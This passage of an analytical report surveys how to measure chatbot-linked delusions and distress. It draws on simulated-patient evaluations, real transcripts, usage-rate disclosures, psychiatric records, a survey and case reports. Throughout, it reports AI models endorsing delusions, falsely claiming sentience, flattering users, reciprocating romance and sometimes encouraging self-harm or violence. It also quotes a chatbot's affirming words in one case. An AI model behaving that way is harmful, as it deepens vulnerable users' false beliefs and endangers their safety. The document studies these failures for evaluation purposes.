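Testers have to simulate susceptible people to find out how models treat them. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an early attempt, used short scripted conversations in which a user moves from ordinary questions to fixed delusions. Many of the models tested confirmed the delusions. Documented cases often run to hundreds or thousands of messages, so later researchers used longer conversations.

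*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) is a study by Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues at the City University of New York and King's College London. One of them played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. Lee's conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant lasted 116 turns, and by the end the chatbot had taken a name and claimed to be conscious.

The researchers then gave this transcript to five other models, as if each had written the chatbot's side, and followed it with test messages. In some of these, Lee proposed stopping his psychiatric medication or cutting off his family. Each model answered 12 messages with no history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116 turns. It answered another four with the full history only. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour and from 0 to 3 for protective behaviour, without knowing which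 model had written it.

| Model | Risk | Safety | Significant changes with a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | More risk |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 1.51 | 0.37 | More risk, less safety |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | More safety |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Less risk, more safety |

Grok was risky from the first message, but GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full transcript. A test that used only opening messages would have made GPT-4o look much safer than it was for a user like Lee. It would also have missed an improvement in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which both intervened more firmly as the signs of illness accumulated.

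The differences between the two groups of models are large enough to take seriously, but they come from tests with a single fictional patient and mostly one reply per message. When the researchers generated five more replies in each of two cases, the results were largely the same.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) simulated the onset of an illness by sending 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of an imaginary month. The fictional user starts out stressed, isolated and short of sleep, asks increasingly suspicious questions about technology, and ends up with psychotic ideas that involve the AI. Four psychology students rated how each model interpreted the situation on each simulated day.

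| Models | First day the model raised possible illness | Days it advised a break from chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 3, 4 and 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 to 26 | 0 to 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Never | 0 |

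A model can recognise an illness without responding well to it. Both versions of GPT-5.1 eventually treated the user as unwell, but they offered themselves as a source of support and never suggested that the user talk to them less. Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested this almost from the start. Sterna and colleagues also fault its response, because it treated the user as a patient too early and then withdrew.

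How serious that fault is depends on how the model treats users who stay well, which the test did not measure. Its only user became ill. Most tired, worried people who ask odd questions about technology do not become ill, and a model that sent all of them to a doctor on the third day would annoy many healthy users. A full evaluation would need a second script in which the user turns out to be fine.

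The script was also fixed, so the user's next message was the same whether the model had encouraged the delusion or challenged it. A real person might have taken the advice on day 3 and gone to bed, or been offended and switched to a more agreeable chatbot.

### DelusionEval and the transcripts of real users

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real conversations instead of an invented patient. They collected transcripts from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm connected with their chatbot use. They then selected 589 excerpts, most about 20 messages long, in which the original chatbot had behaved in ways linked to delusions.

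The researchers had a new model reply to each user message. After each reply, they returned to the original transcript for the next message, so a good reply never changed the course of the conversation. An automated judge, GPT-5.1, looked for 16 kinds of behaviour. The table gives three of them, each as a share of the replies the judge scored for that behaviour.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Misled the user about being sentient | Discouraged self-harm when the user was at risk |
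|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (low reasoning) | 19.4% | 26.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% | 25.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |

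Newer and larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on all three measures, and GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo (36.7% against 18.5%). GPT-5.4 clearly improved on both GPT models, but it still failed to discourage self-harm in 30% of its replies to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts.

The last row makes every model look better than it should, because Moore and colleagues chose passages in which the original chatbots had behaved badly, and almost any second attempt would be better. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet when the researchers ran it again, its rate for delusional behaviours as a group fell from 86.2% to 50.3%. Part of that drop may also have occurred because the test left out features of the ChatGPT app, such as memory of earlier conversations. The rerun is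 the fairer baseline, and GPT-5.4's rate of 15.6% is about two thirds lower.

The judge agreed with human labels about 78% of the time, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. Multiplying these percentages by 100 million conversations a day would not give a valid daily total, because they measure how models behave in some of the worst passages from 18 people's lives, not how often such passages occur.

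With 350 more messages of history, GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This seems to contradict Nicholls and colleagues, who found that a long history made GPT-5.2 safer. The design of the tests may matter more than the difference in model version. Lee's test compared a long history with none, so the transcript supplied the evidence that he was ill. In DelusionEval, the last 20 messages usually contained that evidence already, and the older ones may mainly have added more examples of a chatbot playing along. If so, a longer history makes a model safer only until the signs of illness are clear, after which it makes the model less safe.

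### Why typical users are the wrong test subjects

These studies show that a model's behaviour depends heavily on who is talking to it and for how long. A developer who tests only with typical users may misjudge the model's behaviour, even if the test is very large. In this invented example, susceptible readers take part in 1% of 100 million daily conversations. The model gives them harmful replies more often, and they are also more likely to act on those replies.

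| | Susceptible readers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a day | 1 million | 99 million |
| Harmful replies | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Readers who act on a harmful reply | 20% | 1% |
| Successful influences a day | 200 | 1 |

The true total is about 201 a day, but a developer who tested only typical users and assumed everyone was like them would expect 1 a day.

Even testing a fair sample of all users would leave the estimate of harm too low. The developer would correctly find about 1,100 harmful replies a day, and a separate persuasion experiment on a fair sample of readers would correctly find that 1.2% of them act on such replies. Multiplying the two gives 13 successful influences a day, about a fifteenth of the true number, because the harmful replies go mostly to the people who act on them. The persuasion trials and the model tests each measured only one of these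 two quantities, so multiplying their averages would understate the harm for the same reason.

The two factors may go together. Luke Nicholls suggested to 404 Media, in *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, that the more people like a model and see it as a being, the more they may trust what it tells them. If so, the people with the longest and most intimate conversations would be the most inclined to believe the chatbot, and with a model like GPT-4o they would also get the riskiest replies.

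A model can also adapt in ways that protect the reader. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusion-related language in conversations with AI escalated much less when the replies took account of a running score of how delusional the user's messages had become. If a model becomes more careful with susceptible users, as GPT-5.2 did with Lee, a test on typical users will overstate the harm. The developer can't tell whether such a test overstates or understates the harm without testing susceptible users separately.

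One solution is to simulate far more susceptible users than a fair sample would contain, then weight the results by how common such users are. This is importance sampling applied to readers instead of replies. In the example, a fair sample of 100,000 simulated users would include about 1,000 susceptible ones and produce only one harmful reply to them on average. If half of the 100,000 were susceptible, they would receive about 50 harmful replies. But simulation can't supply the weights, because they depend on how many of the developer's actual users resemble Lee.

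## Rates measured in real conversations

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rates from their users' conversations, which give some idea of how many users resemble Lee. These are the closest available measurements of the per-conversation rate in the expected-harm formula, though neither company measured that exact rate.

### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for what they call situational disempowerment in 1,499,397 conversations, randomly sampled from consumer traffic on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest might ask an AI to write their public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates their position and they send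 it anyway, they have acted against their values even though they understood the facts.

A transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they did afterwards. The researchers therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A conversation has reality distortion potential if it could leave the user with false beliefs, value judgment distortion potential if the user hands moral judgments over to the AI, and action distortion potential if the user lets the AI make personal decisions or write personal messages. The measure closest to successful influence is actualised disempowerment, where the transcript contains signs that the distortion happened, such as a user who reports acting on a false belief or regrets sending a message that Claude wrote.

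To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233, or about 7%. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe for the three kinds of disempowerment potential. It also rated four conditions that might add to the risk: the user's vulnerability, their attachment to the AI, their dependence on it, and how far they treated it as an authority. It looked for signs of actualised disempowerment in conversations it had rated moderate or severe for potential.

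| Finding | Share of conversations | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Severe user vulnerability | 0.33% | 1 in 300 |
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Actualised reality distortion | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actualised action distortion | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |
| Actualised value judgment distortion | None found | |

The classifier checked for actualised reality distortion in conversations with moderate potential as well as severe, so the actualised cases are not a subset of the severe ones. About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe reality distortion potential, and in about 720 of them, or one in ten, the user seemed to have adopted the distorted belief.

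In one group of about 50 such conversations, users came to believe, for example, that the police were watching them or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. Some cancelled subscriptions, sent confrontational messages or ended relationships, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. In a group of about 50 conversations with actualised action distortion, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, saying the words did not sound like them.

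The rate of 0.048% is 48 times the 1 in 100,000 in the illustrative example. At 100 million conversations a day, it would mean 48,000 cases of actualised reality distortion daily, along with 18,000 cases of actualised action distortion. But some of these harms are minor, such as a cancelled subscription, and some of these people would have ended up with the same belief anyway. If 1 in 48 cases of reality distortion were a serious harm that would not otherwise have happened, the rate of serious harm would be 1 in 100,000, the same as in the example.

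### Subjects and patterns

Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health and wellness, and about 5% of those on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all the conversations.

A chatbot whose users write less code and talk more about their private lives would probably have a higher average rate, even if it ran on the same model. Conversations about relationships would add 0.4 percentage points to the average if they made up 5% of the total, and 1.6 points if they made up 20%. This is one reason Claude's rates may not hold for ChatGPT. Another is that the two companies' models behave differently with the same user.

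When Claude distorted reality, it most often did so by agreeing with what the user already believed, and next most often by giving precise answers about things nobody could know. It seldom did so by inventing things. These conversations were most often about what some other person thought or felt. Typically the user asked for confirmation, got it and built on it, so the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

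When users handed over their decisions, Claude most often wrote a complete script for them. Many returned for instructions at each new step, and few objected. Most people seem more independent than this. Anthropic (2026) let outside researchers study about 250,000 conversations from each of several later samples, and a Stanford University team found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of them. They also usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. But more than half of the conversations involved handing over work that affected other people or was hard to undo.

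Disempowerment potential was more common, and more often actualised, in conversations with users who were more vulnerable, attached, dependent or deferential. Attachment and deference had the strongest links with actualisation. This supports the concern that the riskiest replies go to the people most likely to act on them. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the same model rated the user and the risk from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation could have raised all the ratings together.

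### Approval and the trend over time

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true of all three kinds of potential. Users also gave above-average ratings to conversations with actualised reality distortion, but much lower ratings to those with signs of actualised action distortion. People who regret sending a message know that something went wrong, but people with a new false belief usually don't, so a provider that waited for complaints would hear about many of the regretted messages and few of the false beliefs.

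Williams and colleagues showed how training on such ratings can go wrong. Developers often guide a chatbot's training with a preference model, a model that predicts which reply people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and the preference model chose among them. Its choices were about as likely to be disempowering as a reply picked at random. This result is better than the users' ratings would suggest, but training with this preference model alone would probably not remove the problem.

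In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. The share stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before the sharp rise, but the increase continued over several months, which a new release alone would not explain. People also talked more about risky subjects, but the rates rose within those subjects too.

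Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, and the mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Suppose 1,000 people rate a conversation, 100 about personal matters and 900 about technical ones. If the model improves and half of the technical users stop leaving ratings because they no longer have a mistake to complain about, the personal share rises from 10% to 18% without any change in the personal conversations. Signs of actualised disempowerment also became more common in the summer of 2025, then declined towards the end of the year.

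### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives rates for ChatGPT as shares of weekly users and as shares of all messages. The last column of the table shows the user shares applied to today's 1.2 billion weekly users, assuming the shares have not changed.

| Possible sign of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week today |
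|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.8 million |
| Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

Based on the 800 million weekly users at the time, Platformer estimated the numbers at 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million. Adding the rows would count some people twice, because one person can show several of these signs. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

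OpenAI published these figures along with an update to GPT-5, then the default model in ChatGPT. It reported three kinds of improvement:

| Area | Fall in undesired replies in real use | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Acceptable replies in hard tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
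| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

OpenAI did not say how common undesired replies had been in real use, so nobody outside the company can convert the first column into a number of conversations. A 65% fall could take the rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The hard tests don't provide this rate, because OpenAI built them from cases its models were handling badly and warns that their error rates do not represent average traffic. The clinicians' verdicts are also uncertain, because the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

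User growth has offset part of the gain. If undesired replies became 65% rarer while weekly users rose from 800 million to 1.2 billion, the total number of such replies fell by about 47%.

OpenAI's later announcements have focused on its models' test results. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a new user count but no new rates of distress. In October 2026 the company said that newer models had followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*.

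### Per message, per conversation and per user

The share of messages with signs of psychosis or mania is a seventh of the share of users with such signs. If these users each send as many messages as the average user, about one in seven of their messages contains a sign. If they send three times as many, about one in 21 does.

The next table shows how the same set of facts produces three different rates. It assumes a million weekly users, each with five conversations of eight messages. Of these users, 700 show signs of psychosis or mania, in a total of 4,000 messages, which matches OpenAI's figures. The number of conversations containing these signs is invented, at two for each affected user.

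| Unit | Total in a week | With signs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 700 | 0.07% |
| Conversations | 5 million | 1,400 | 0.028% |
| Messages | 40 million | 4,000 | 0.01% |

A company that wanted to look safe would quote the last row, and a critic would quote the first. Counting users is the right way to estimate how many people need help, while counting messages is more useful for judging how often the model has to get a reply right.

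The period a rate covers matters as much as its unit. If the same people show signs every week, the yearly share of users is also 0.07%, but if different people do so each week, it is about 3.6%. From the weekly rate alone, we can tell only that the true yearly figure must lie between these, though OpenAI could work it out from its records.

Claude's rates are per conversation and OpenAI's are per user, so they can't be compared directly. If each user has five conversations a week, a rate of 0.048% per conversation could mean that anywhere from 0.048% of users are affected each week (if all five conversations of each affected user show the problem) to 0.24% (if no one is affected twice). Severe distress on Claude (0.33% of conversations) therefore can't be called twice as common as suicidal planning on ChatGPT (0.15% of users), and the two categories also cover different things.

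ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so they must have at least 1.2 billion conversations a week, or about 171 million a day, unless many of them only continue an old conversation. At Claude's rate, there would be about 82,000 cases of actualised reality distortion a day instead of 48,000.

Definitions can change a rate even more than units do. A study of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, summarised by the medical information service epocrates, used two definitions of a conversation about mental health. It found that 0.21% of conversations involved an identifiable real person seeking help with a psychological problem, while 4.90%, about 23 times as many, had any mental-health content.

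Some risks are visible only across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes users who hint at a harmful intention in one conversation and make a related request in another, where it looks innocent. ChatGPT now keeps short notes on serious warning signs for a limited time so it can connect the two. Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately, so they would have missed such cases.

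### When most of the flags are wrong

Rare events are hard to count because even a very accurate classifier makes more mistakes than there are real cases to find. Suppose that 0.05% of conversations contain a real case. A classifier catches 90% of them, which is its sensitivity, and correctly clears 99.9% of the other conversations, which is its specificity. In a million conversations, it would give these results:

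| | Real cases | Other conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 450 | About 1,000 | About 1,450 |

The classifier flags about 0.145% of conversations, nearly three times the true rate, and only 31% of its flags are right. If r is the true rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, then:

Share of flags that are right = s × r / (s × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r))

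If real cases were 100 times as common, at 5%, about 98% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote to its October figures. It accepts some false alarms because a stricter classifier would miss more people in danger.

The classifier for actualised reality distortion must have a higher specificity than the one in this example. A specificity of 99.9% would have produced false flags in about 0.1% of conversations, but the classifier flagged only 0.048%. Even if all those flags were wrong, its specificity would be about 99.95%.

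That still doesn't show that most of the flags were right. Suppose the classifier wrongly flagged 0.02% of conversations and correctly flagged another 0.028%. Then 42% of its flags would be wrong. If it also caught only half of the real cases, the true rate would be 0.056%, which is higher than the published figure. False alarms and missed cases can roughly cancel out, but they may not.

The researchers checked Claude Opus 4.5's severity ratings against one person's labels on 50 conversations, with seven ratings for each. The model gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. When the lower level is more common, errors of one level can greatly inflate the count at the higher level. About 1,140 conversations were rated as having severe reality distortion potential and about 6,000 as having moderate potential. If the model had wrongly rated another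 5% of the moderate ones as severe, about 300 of the 1,140 would be mistakes.

The researchers checked the classifiers for actualised disempowerment much less. They adjusted the instructions until the results matched their own judgment on a handful of examples from the rated conversations. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have raised many while searching those conversations. This is some evidence against frequent errors, but a false alarm in 1 conversation in 5,000 would be easy to miss. By the rule of three, ruling out that error rate would take about 15,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

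Having people read a random 200 of the flagged conversations would be easier, and would be enough to estimate the share of correct flags to within about 7 percentage points, but privacy rules prevent this. Anthropic says that a badly worded question can make its analysis tool put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. One error was visible in the summaries of conversations classified as users treating Claude as an authority. In the second most common kind, the user was giving the orders and Claude was playing the servant.

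Sharma and colleagues think their rates of actualised disempowerment are probably lower bounds. They can detect a case only if the user mentions it in the same conversation. A user may send a bad message on Claude's advice and never return to say so, or adopt a false belief without realising it. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, the initial screening also removed about 12% of those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential.

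The published rates are lower bounds only if missed cases outnumber false alarms. That seems likely for action distortion, since people have little reason to report back to a chatbot after an embarrassing message. It is less clear for reality distortion, because the classifier has to label beliefs as false using only the conversation, and a user who says a former partner is following them may be right.

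### Distress that people bring to the chat

None of OpenAI's three weekly figures measures harm that ChatGPT caused. A person who was already manic when they opened the app counts the same as one who became manic after weeks of talking to it. OpenAI points out that distress exists in every society, so any service with this many users will have some who are in a crisis. Heightened attachment is the category most closely tied to the product, because nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without having used it, but a lonely user may have been lonely before they started.

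Sharma and colleagues separate the two more clearly. Vulnerability describes the user's condition, whereas reality distortion potential depends on what the AI told them. Severe vulnerability was more than four times as common as severe reality distortion potential, so most severely vulnerable users did not have their delusions confirmed in that conversation. Even when the AI did confirm a false belief, the user often already held it. The chatbot may then have strengthened the belief or delayed a challenge to it, but a single transcript can't show by how much.

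Tests with simulated users give an idea of how often a model adds to an existing problem. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of leading models. It used anonymised information about real ChatGPT and Claude conversations to make the simulated users more realistic. In results published in August 2026, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

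If 840,000 people a week show signs of psychosis or mania, a model that reinforced them 2% of the time would do so for about 17,000 people. At 36% the number would be about 300,000, and at 69% about 580,000. These totals are probably too high, because Transluce deliberately made many of its simulated users difficult and some of the 840,000 may be false alarms. But the number of people in distress is the same in all three cases, so most of the difference in harm would come from the model.

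Providers could measure more directly how much their models contribute to psychosis. When OpenAI prepares to replace a model, it could give the new one to a random group of users first, keep a second group on the old one, and compare how many people in each group show signs of psychosis in the following weeks. With a weekly rate of 0.07%, about two million users in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference. That is too many people for a laboratory trial, but less than 1% of ChatGPT's users.

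The comparison could also mislead, because people may confide more in a warmer model, making it appear to cause distress they already had. To rule that out, researchers would need to know what happened to users outside the chat, for instance from clinical records or surveys.

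## Clinical records, surveys and cases

Chat transcripts rarely show whether a user ended up in hospital, lost a job or recovered. Doctors, friends and courts see some of these outcomes, but they often learn about the chatbot only if somebody mentions it. Most of the reports concern AI-associated psychosis, which is a descriptive label rather than a diagnosis. It refers to delusions that begin or worsen alongside heavy chatbot use. A delusion is a false belief that someone keeps despite clear evidence against it. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality that can also involve hallucinations and disordered speech.

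### Two searches of psychiatric records

For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, the Danish researchers Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services, which serve about 1.4 million people. Petrova describes the search in *AI and mental health* (2026). The records held more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients from September 2022 to June 2025. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested at their request.

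The researchers found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of them read the notes independently, discussed any disagreements, and concluded that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. Delusions had worsened in 11 cases. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or questions about self-injury, and five involved eating disorders that patients had reinforced by fixating on calories. A few patients had worse mania or used a chatbot compulsively to relieve intrusive thoughts. The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

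Only about 1 patient in 430 had a note that mentioned a chatbot, but many more must have used one by 2025. The search therefore measured what staff wrote down, and staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. It also missed patients whose notes named only another company's product. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg. Recorded cases rose over time, which he attributes partly to growing awareness among staff. But some of the 38 patients might have got worse even without a chatbot, so the search could also have overcounted harm.

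The American study is Bergson, Vassall and colleagues' *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), first posted in June 2026 and published in final form in October. It covers 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and mid-April 2026, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The study began after clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients with delusions about AI, so its rate could be higher than a typical hospital's.

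The June abstract, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, explains the method. The researchers searched for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI" and kept only patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters then read the notes and divided the 73 remaining patients into groups:

| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
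| AI-associated psychosis | 28 | 61% |
| Neutral chatbot use | 17 | 18% |
| Delusions about AI, no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 29% |

The last group shows that a delusion about AI is not good evidence that a chatbot caused it. People have long built new technology into their delusions, and psychiatrists wrote about delusions of an "influencing machine" as early as 1919.

The raters also judged the chatbot's role in the 28 cases of AI-associated psychosis. According to Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026), the chatbot had amplified already distorted ideas in 18 cases, was the object of the delusion in six, had set off new symptoms in only three, and had helped to write the delusional story in one. The raters worked from doctors' notes and used a scale that nobody has validated clinically.

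The high share of first episodes could mean that people are most open to a chatbot's explanations when strange experiences are new to them, as one of the researchers, Julia Sheffield, suggests. It could also mean that doctors question new patients more thoroughly. But then doctors should have found more neutral chatbot use among new patients too, and only three of the 17 neutral users were in a first episode. These patients would have been hard to pick out beforehand. They were younger than the other groups but did not differ from them in past admissions, medication or suicide attempts, according to Kommersant's *Исследователи в США описали влияние чат-ботов на развитие ИИ-психоза* (2026).

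Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Bergson and colleagues point to that model's sycophancy. Growth in use could explain the timing just as well. If ChatGPT averaged 100 million weekly users during the study period before the release and 500 million after it, about 87% of cases would fall in the later part even if the risk per user stayed constant. Those averages roughly fit OpenAI's published figures, and the actual share of cases was 86%.

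Twenty-eight cases in 40 months is about one every six weeks for an entire medical centre, so many psychiatrists would never see one. That may explain why their impressions differ so much. According to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), John Torous, who treats psychosis in Boston, expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came. A psychiatrist quoted in University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* had begun asking patients about chatbots but had not yet treated anyone whose psychosis had been triggered by one.

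### A survey about friends and relatives

Most people with odd new beliefs never see a psychiatrist, but their friends may notice. In 2025 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis. He did not tell them the subject beforehand, so that people with a story to tell would be no more likely to take part. His post *In Search Of AI Psychosis* reports the results.

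"Close" meant the respondent, their family, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. Alexander assumed this came to 150 people per respondent, so his 4,156 respondents covered 623,400 people. They reported 77 cases, or about 1 in 8,000. He rounded this to 1 in 10,000 and treated it as a yearly rate, because chatbots had been popular for only about a year.

To test the method, he also asked how many people close to the respondents had an identical twin or were named Michael. If the figure of 150 were badly wrong, these results would have been wrong too. The survey gave 0.3% for twins, compared with a known rate of 0.4%, and 1.2% for Michaels, compared with 1.3% in the United States.

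This is good evidence for the figure of 150, but it doesn't test whether people can recognise a rare illness. Respondents knew nearly two Michaels each on average, but only about 0.02 people with AI psychosis. If 1 respondent in 100 had reported one person too many, the count of Michaels would have been less than 1% too high. The same mistake would account for 42 of the 77 reported cases of AI psychosis.

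Respondents may also have missed many cases, because people don't always know about their friends' delusions. Isolated people are particularly easy to miss, because few people would count them among their 100 closest friends. If isolation makes people more susceptible, the survey undercounts the group most at risk. The time period creates an error in the other direction, because ChatGPT had been public for more than two years. If the 77 cases built up over two years, the yearly rate is half what Alexander calculated.

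He could classify 66 of the descriptions that respondents gave. Six did not seem to involve psychosis at all, and the other 60 were a mixture:

| Description of the person | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| Not psychotic before, but had a major risk factor | 19 |
| No known risk factor, and now has eccentric beliefs | 16 |
| No known risk factor, and now fully psychotic | 6 |

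Only the last row meets his strict definition. It has six of the 60 cases, which gives a strict rate of 1 in 100,000 a year. With so few cases, chance alone could put that rate anywhere between about 1 in 250,000 and 1 in 50,000. Also, "no known risk factor" means only that the respondent did not mention one.

The strict definition leaves out people whom a chatbot may have harmed. Someone with post-traumatic stress disorder who becomes psychotic after months of encouragement from a chatbot has been harmed, even though they were already vulnerable. If everyone in the second row became psychotic because of a chatbot, the rate would be about 1 in 24,000.

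### How a delusion develops

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), by psychiatrists in San Francisco, is the first detailed clinical report of new psychosis alongside chatbot use. It describes "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional who had worked with language models and understood how they function. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using GPT-4o, partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

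The chatbot at first told her it could not replace her brother and that a full copy of his consciousness was impossible. She kept giving it details about him and told it to use "magical realism energy". During another sleepless night, it listed traces he had left online and said tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging. As she became convinced, it told her she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something". Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing she could talk to her brother.

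Her delusions cleared with medication. She later stopped taking the antipsychotic, restarted a stimulant prescribed for attention deficit disorder and went back to long chatbot conversations. She became ill again three months after the first episode, following another stretch of poor sleep. By then ChatGPT ran on GPT-5, which she found much harder to manipulate, and the new delusions arose largely without its encouragement.

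Pierre and colleagues think the chatbot helped the first delusion form, and the transcript supports this view. The relapse is weaker evidence against the chatbot, because the patient's medication, sleep and chatbot use all changed around the same time. Her case also gives little reason to think technical knowledge protects people. In another case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors but not the main cause.

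*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people. The participants came through a survey, a support group and journalists, and all of them, or their families, said that chatbots had caused psychological harm. The researchers read samples to draw up a list of 28 behaviours, and a language model then labelled every message. The model's labels matched the majority view of human raters about 78% of the time.

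More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way. In 37.5% of them, the chatbot told the user that they or their ideas were very important. About half of the participants developed baseless scientific theories, such as ones about faster-than-light travel, and all of them treated the chatbot as sentient at some point.

When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to suggest that it was sentient. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. The study doesn't show whether romance prolonged the conversations or people already absorbed in a chat were more likely to turn romantic.

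The chatbots were unreliable in emergencies. Participants expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages, and the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases but encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. One participant died by suicide. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged those thoughts in only 17% of cases and encouraged them in a third.

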